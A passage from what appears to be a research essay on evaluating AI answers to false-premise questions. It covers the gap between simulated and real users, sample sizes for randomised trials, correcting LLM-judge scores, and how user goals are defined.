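Simulated users tend to say too much. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a model playing someone searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Changing the prompt made little difference to how easily a program could tell simulated users from real ones. This is a serious fault in a test of goal inference. A simulated user who writes "I'm hoping to invest in a confectionery company, so could you tell me the stock symbol for Mars?" has already stated the goal the model was supposed to infer.

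Simulated users are also too easy to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, who took the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models used to simulate users made the agent look better than it did with people. The simulated users were more polite, gave more details at once and complained less.

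*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones from WildChat. It grouped conversations by how the user behaved, then measured how much the mix of behaviours differed, where 0 means no difference. Two sets of real users who wanted help with coding differed by 0.028. The closest simulated user, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246, and the gaps were wider for writing tasks.

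Training a model specifically to play users has had mixed results. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced one such model, UserLM-8b, which came closest to real users on Mehri and colleagues' writing tasks. However, it had been trained on WildChat, the same collection those real users came from. On the customer-service tasks, it scored 62 out of 100 on Zhou, Sun and colleagues' measure of resemblance to people, below several ordinary models. People scored 93 when compared with one another.

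Developers also can't rely on existing checks of simulated users alone. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Three earlier sets of checks each caught only five or six of the ten. Comparing the overall behaviour of simulated and real users could miss a simulated user with the wrong goal. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but were designed after the researchers had seen what the others missed.

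False beliefs may be harder to simulate than goals. A language model playing someone who thinks the company Mars is listed on a stock exchange may have the correct information, and may accept a correction at the first hint of one. People don't always do so, and one student in Bo and colleagues' experiment rejected an accurate correction. Simulated users can reveal replies that fail even with a cooperative asker, but a trial with people is needed to show whether the other replies work.

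### How many people a trial needs

One reason why nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of replies to false-premise questions may be the number of people it would take. The usual formula for the number in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' success rates. The first two numbers give the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent risk of finding one that isn't there. To detect a rise in success from 60 to 65 per cent, the trial needs about 1,470 people per group. With 600 responses per group, Bean and colleagues' study would reliably detect a rise of about eight points from 60 per cent.

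This assumes that everyone in the trial has asked a false-premise question. If only 13 per cent have, and the new method makes no difference to the rest, the average rise is 0.13 × 5 = 0.65 points. The required number then increases to about 89,000 per group, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the average rise.

The trial should therefore include far more faulty questions than occur in ordinary use. The researchers could screen questions before assigning anyone to a group, then enrol 1,470 people with faulty questions and 1,470 with sound ones in each of two groups. At a base rate of 13 per cent, they would have to screen about 22,600 questions to find enough faulty ones, but reading a question is much cheaper than following up a person. They could then estimate the effect in ordinary use by reweighting:

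overall effect = 0.13 × effect on faulty questions + 0.87 × effect on sound questions

The trial would give a good estimate of the first effect, but the overall effect would have a margin of error of about three points either way because most of the weight falls on the sound questions. A loss of 0.75 points on those would cancel the gain, and detecting a loss that small would take about 68,000 people per group.

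A level 2 measurement, counting false alarms on a few thousand questions, could spare the researchers an enormous trial. Suppose the new method objects to 1 per cent of sound questions and leaves its replies to the rest unchanged. If the askers who get an objection would otherwise have succeeded 60 per cent of the time, then even if all of them now fail, the loss on sound questions is at most 0.6 percentage points, less than the 0.75 that would cancel the gain.

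### Whether a score can replace a trial

Developers change their models too often to run a trial each time, so they would like to predict the trial's result from a level 3 score. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that changes that raise the score must also tend to raise users' success, and that matching people's judgements of individual replies is not enough. A company can learn whether the two rise together only from past changes for which it measured both the score and users' success.

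This relationship was weak among 183 past changes in an archive of experiments from the website Upworthy. Under Schultzberg's rule for when a score is good enough, every change went to a trial. The relationship may be stronger for false premises, which these experiments didn't involve, but nobody has collected the results needed to find out.

### Checking the judge

Language models do most of the scoring at levels 2 and 3, and they make mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction for this. Let q₁ be the share of good replies that the judge passes and q₀ the share of bad replies that it fails. If the judge passes a share p of all replies, the true share of good ones is:

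θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, a model whose replies are good 60 per cent of the time gets a raw score of 66 per cent, and one whose replies are good 65 per cent of the time gets 69 per cent. A five-point improvement therefore looks like three points. The formula recovers the true figures if people have checked enough replies to estimate q₁ and q₀.

The correction can go wrong if the judge treats the two models' replies differently. Suppose the better model adds lists of companies and the judge marks down long replies, so that it now passes only 85 per cent of that model's good replies and fails 80 per cent of its bad ones. The better model's raw score drops to 62 per cent, below the other model's 66. Applying the first model's error rates to both makes the better model look about six points worse than the other, when it is five points better. *Bias and Uncertainty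 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises researchers who compare models to justify any use of shared error rates.

Wang and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against three graduate students. They compared the judge's scores and each student's scores with the average of the other two students. The judge came at least as close to that average as the student did for 86 to 93 per cent of the replies, depending on the student and the kind of question. They left out *Cancer-Myth* because it requires medical expertise, so the check doesn't cover some of their most striking results. Because the judge had to ignore helpfulness, the check supports using it at level 2 but not at level 3.

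Researchers could also test a judge by planting faults in good replies, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues did with simulated users. For the Mars query, they could delete the correction, replace the listed confectioners with car makers, or present another company's symbol as Mars's own. A level 3 judge should lower its score for each of these faults. Nobody seems to have published such a test for false-premise questions.

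### Who decides what the goal was

*BASIS* and VagueBench fixed each user's goal in advance, which makes scoring possible, but the score measures only how well a reply serves that goal. In the customer-service tasks, an automatic rule counted a conversation as a success if the final database matched the expected result. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that people playing the customer judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations the rule marked as failures to be successes. They also judged a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. These people, too, were pursuing goals that the researchers had assigned.

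In a trial with real askers, researchers could ask people about their goals, but the timing matters. Someone who has to explain why they want Mars's stock symbol before asking for it may notice the mistake or word the question differently. Someone who explains after reading the reply may adjust their account to fit it. One solution would be to have people send the question, then write down its purpose before they see the reply, with the model never shown what they wrote.

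The false premise can also make the original goal impossible. People who wanted only Mars shares won't get them whatever the reply says, and a trial that counted only purchases would give no credit for telling them the truth. Zhou, Sun and colleagues' survey had a separate category for cases where company policy ruled out the task and the agent correctly said so. A trial of false-premise questions could use a similar category for people who learned that what they wanted doesn't exist.

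Experts and askers may also disagree about the goal. The woman with diabetes who asked how to remove a splinter from her toe wanted it out, while a clinician would want to make sure she didn't lose the toe. She presumably wanted that too, but a survey straight after the reply might record only that she got the instructions she asked for. A medical trial would need to record what the asker wanted, what a clinician thought she needed, and the condition of her toe some weeks later.
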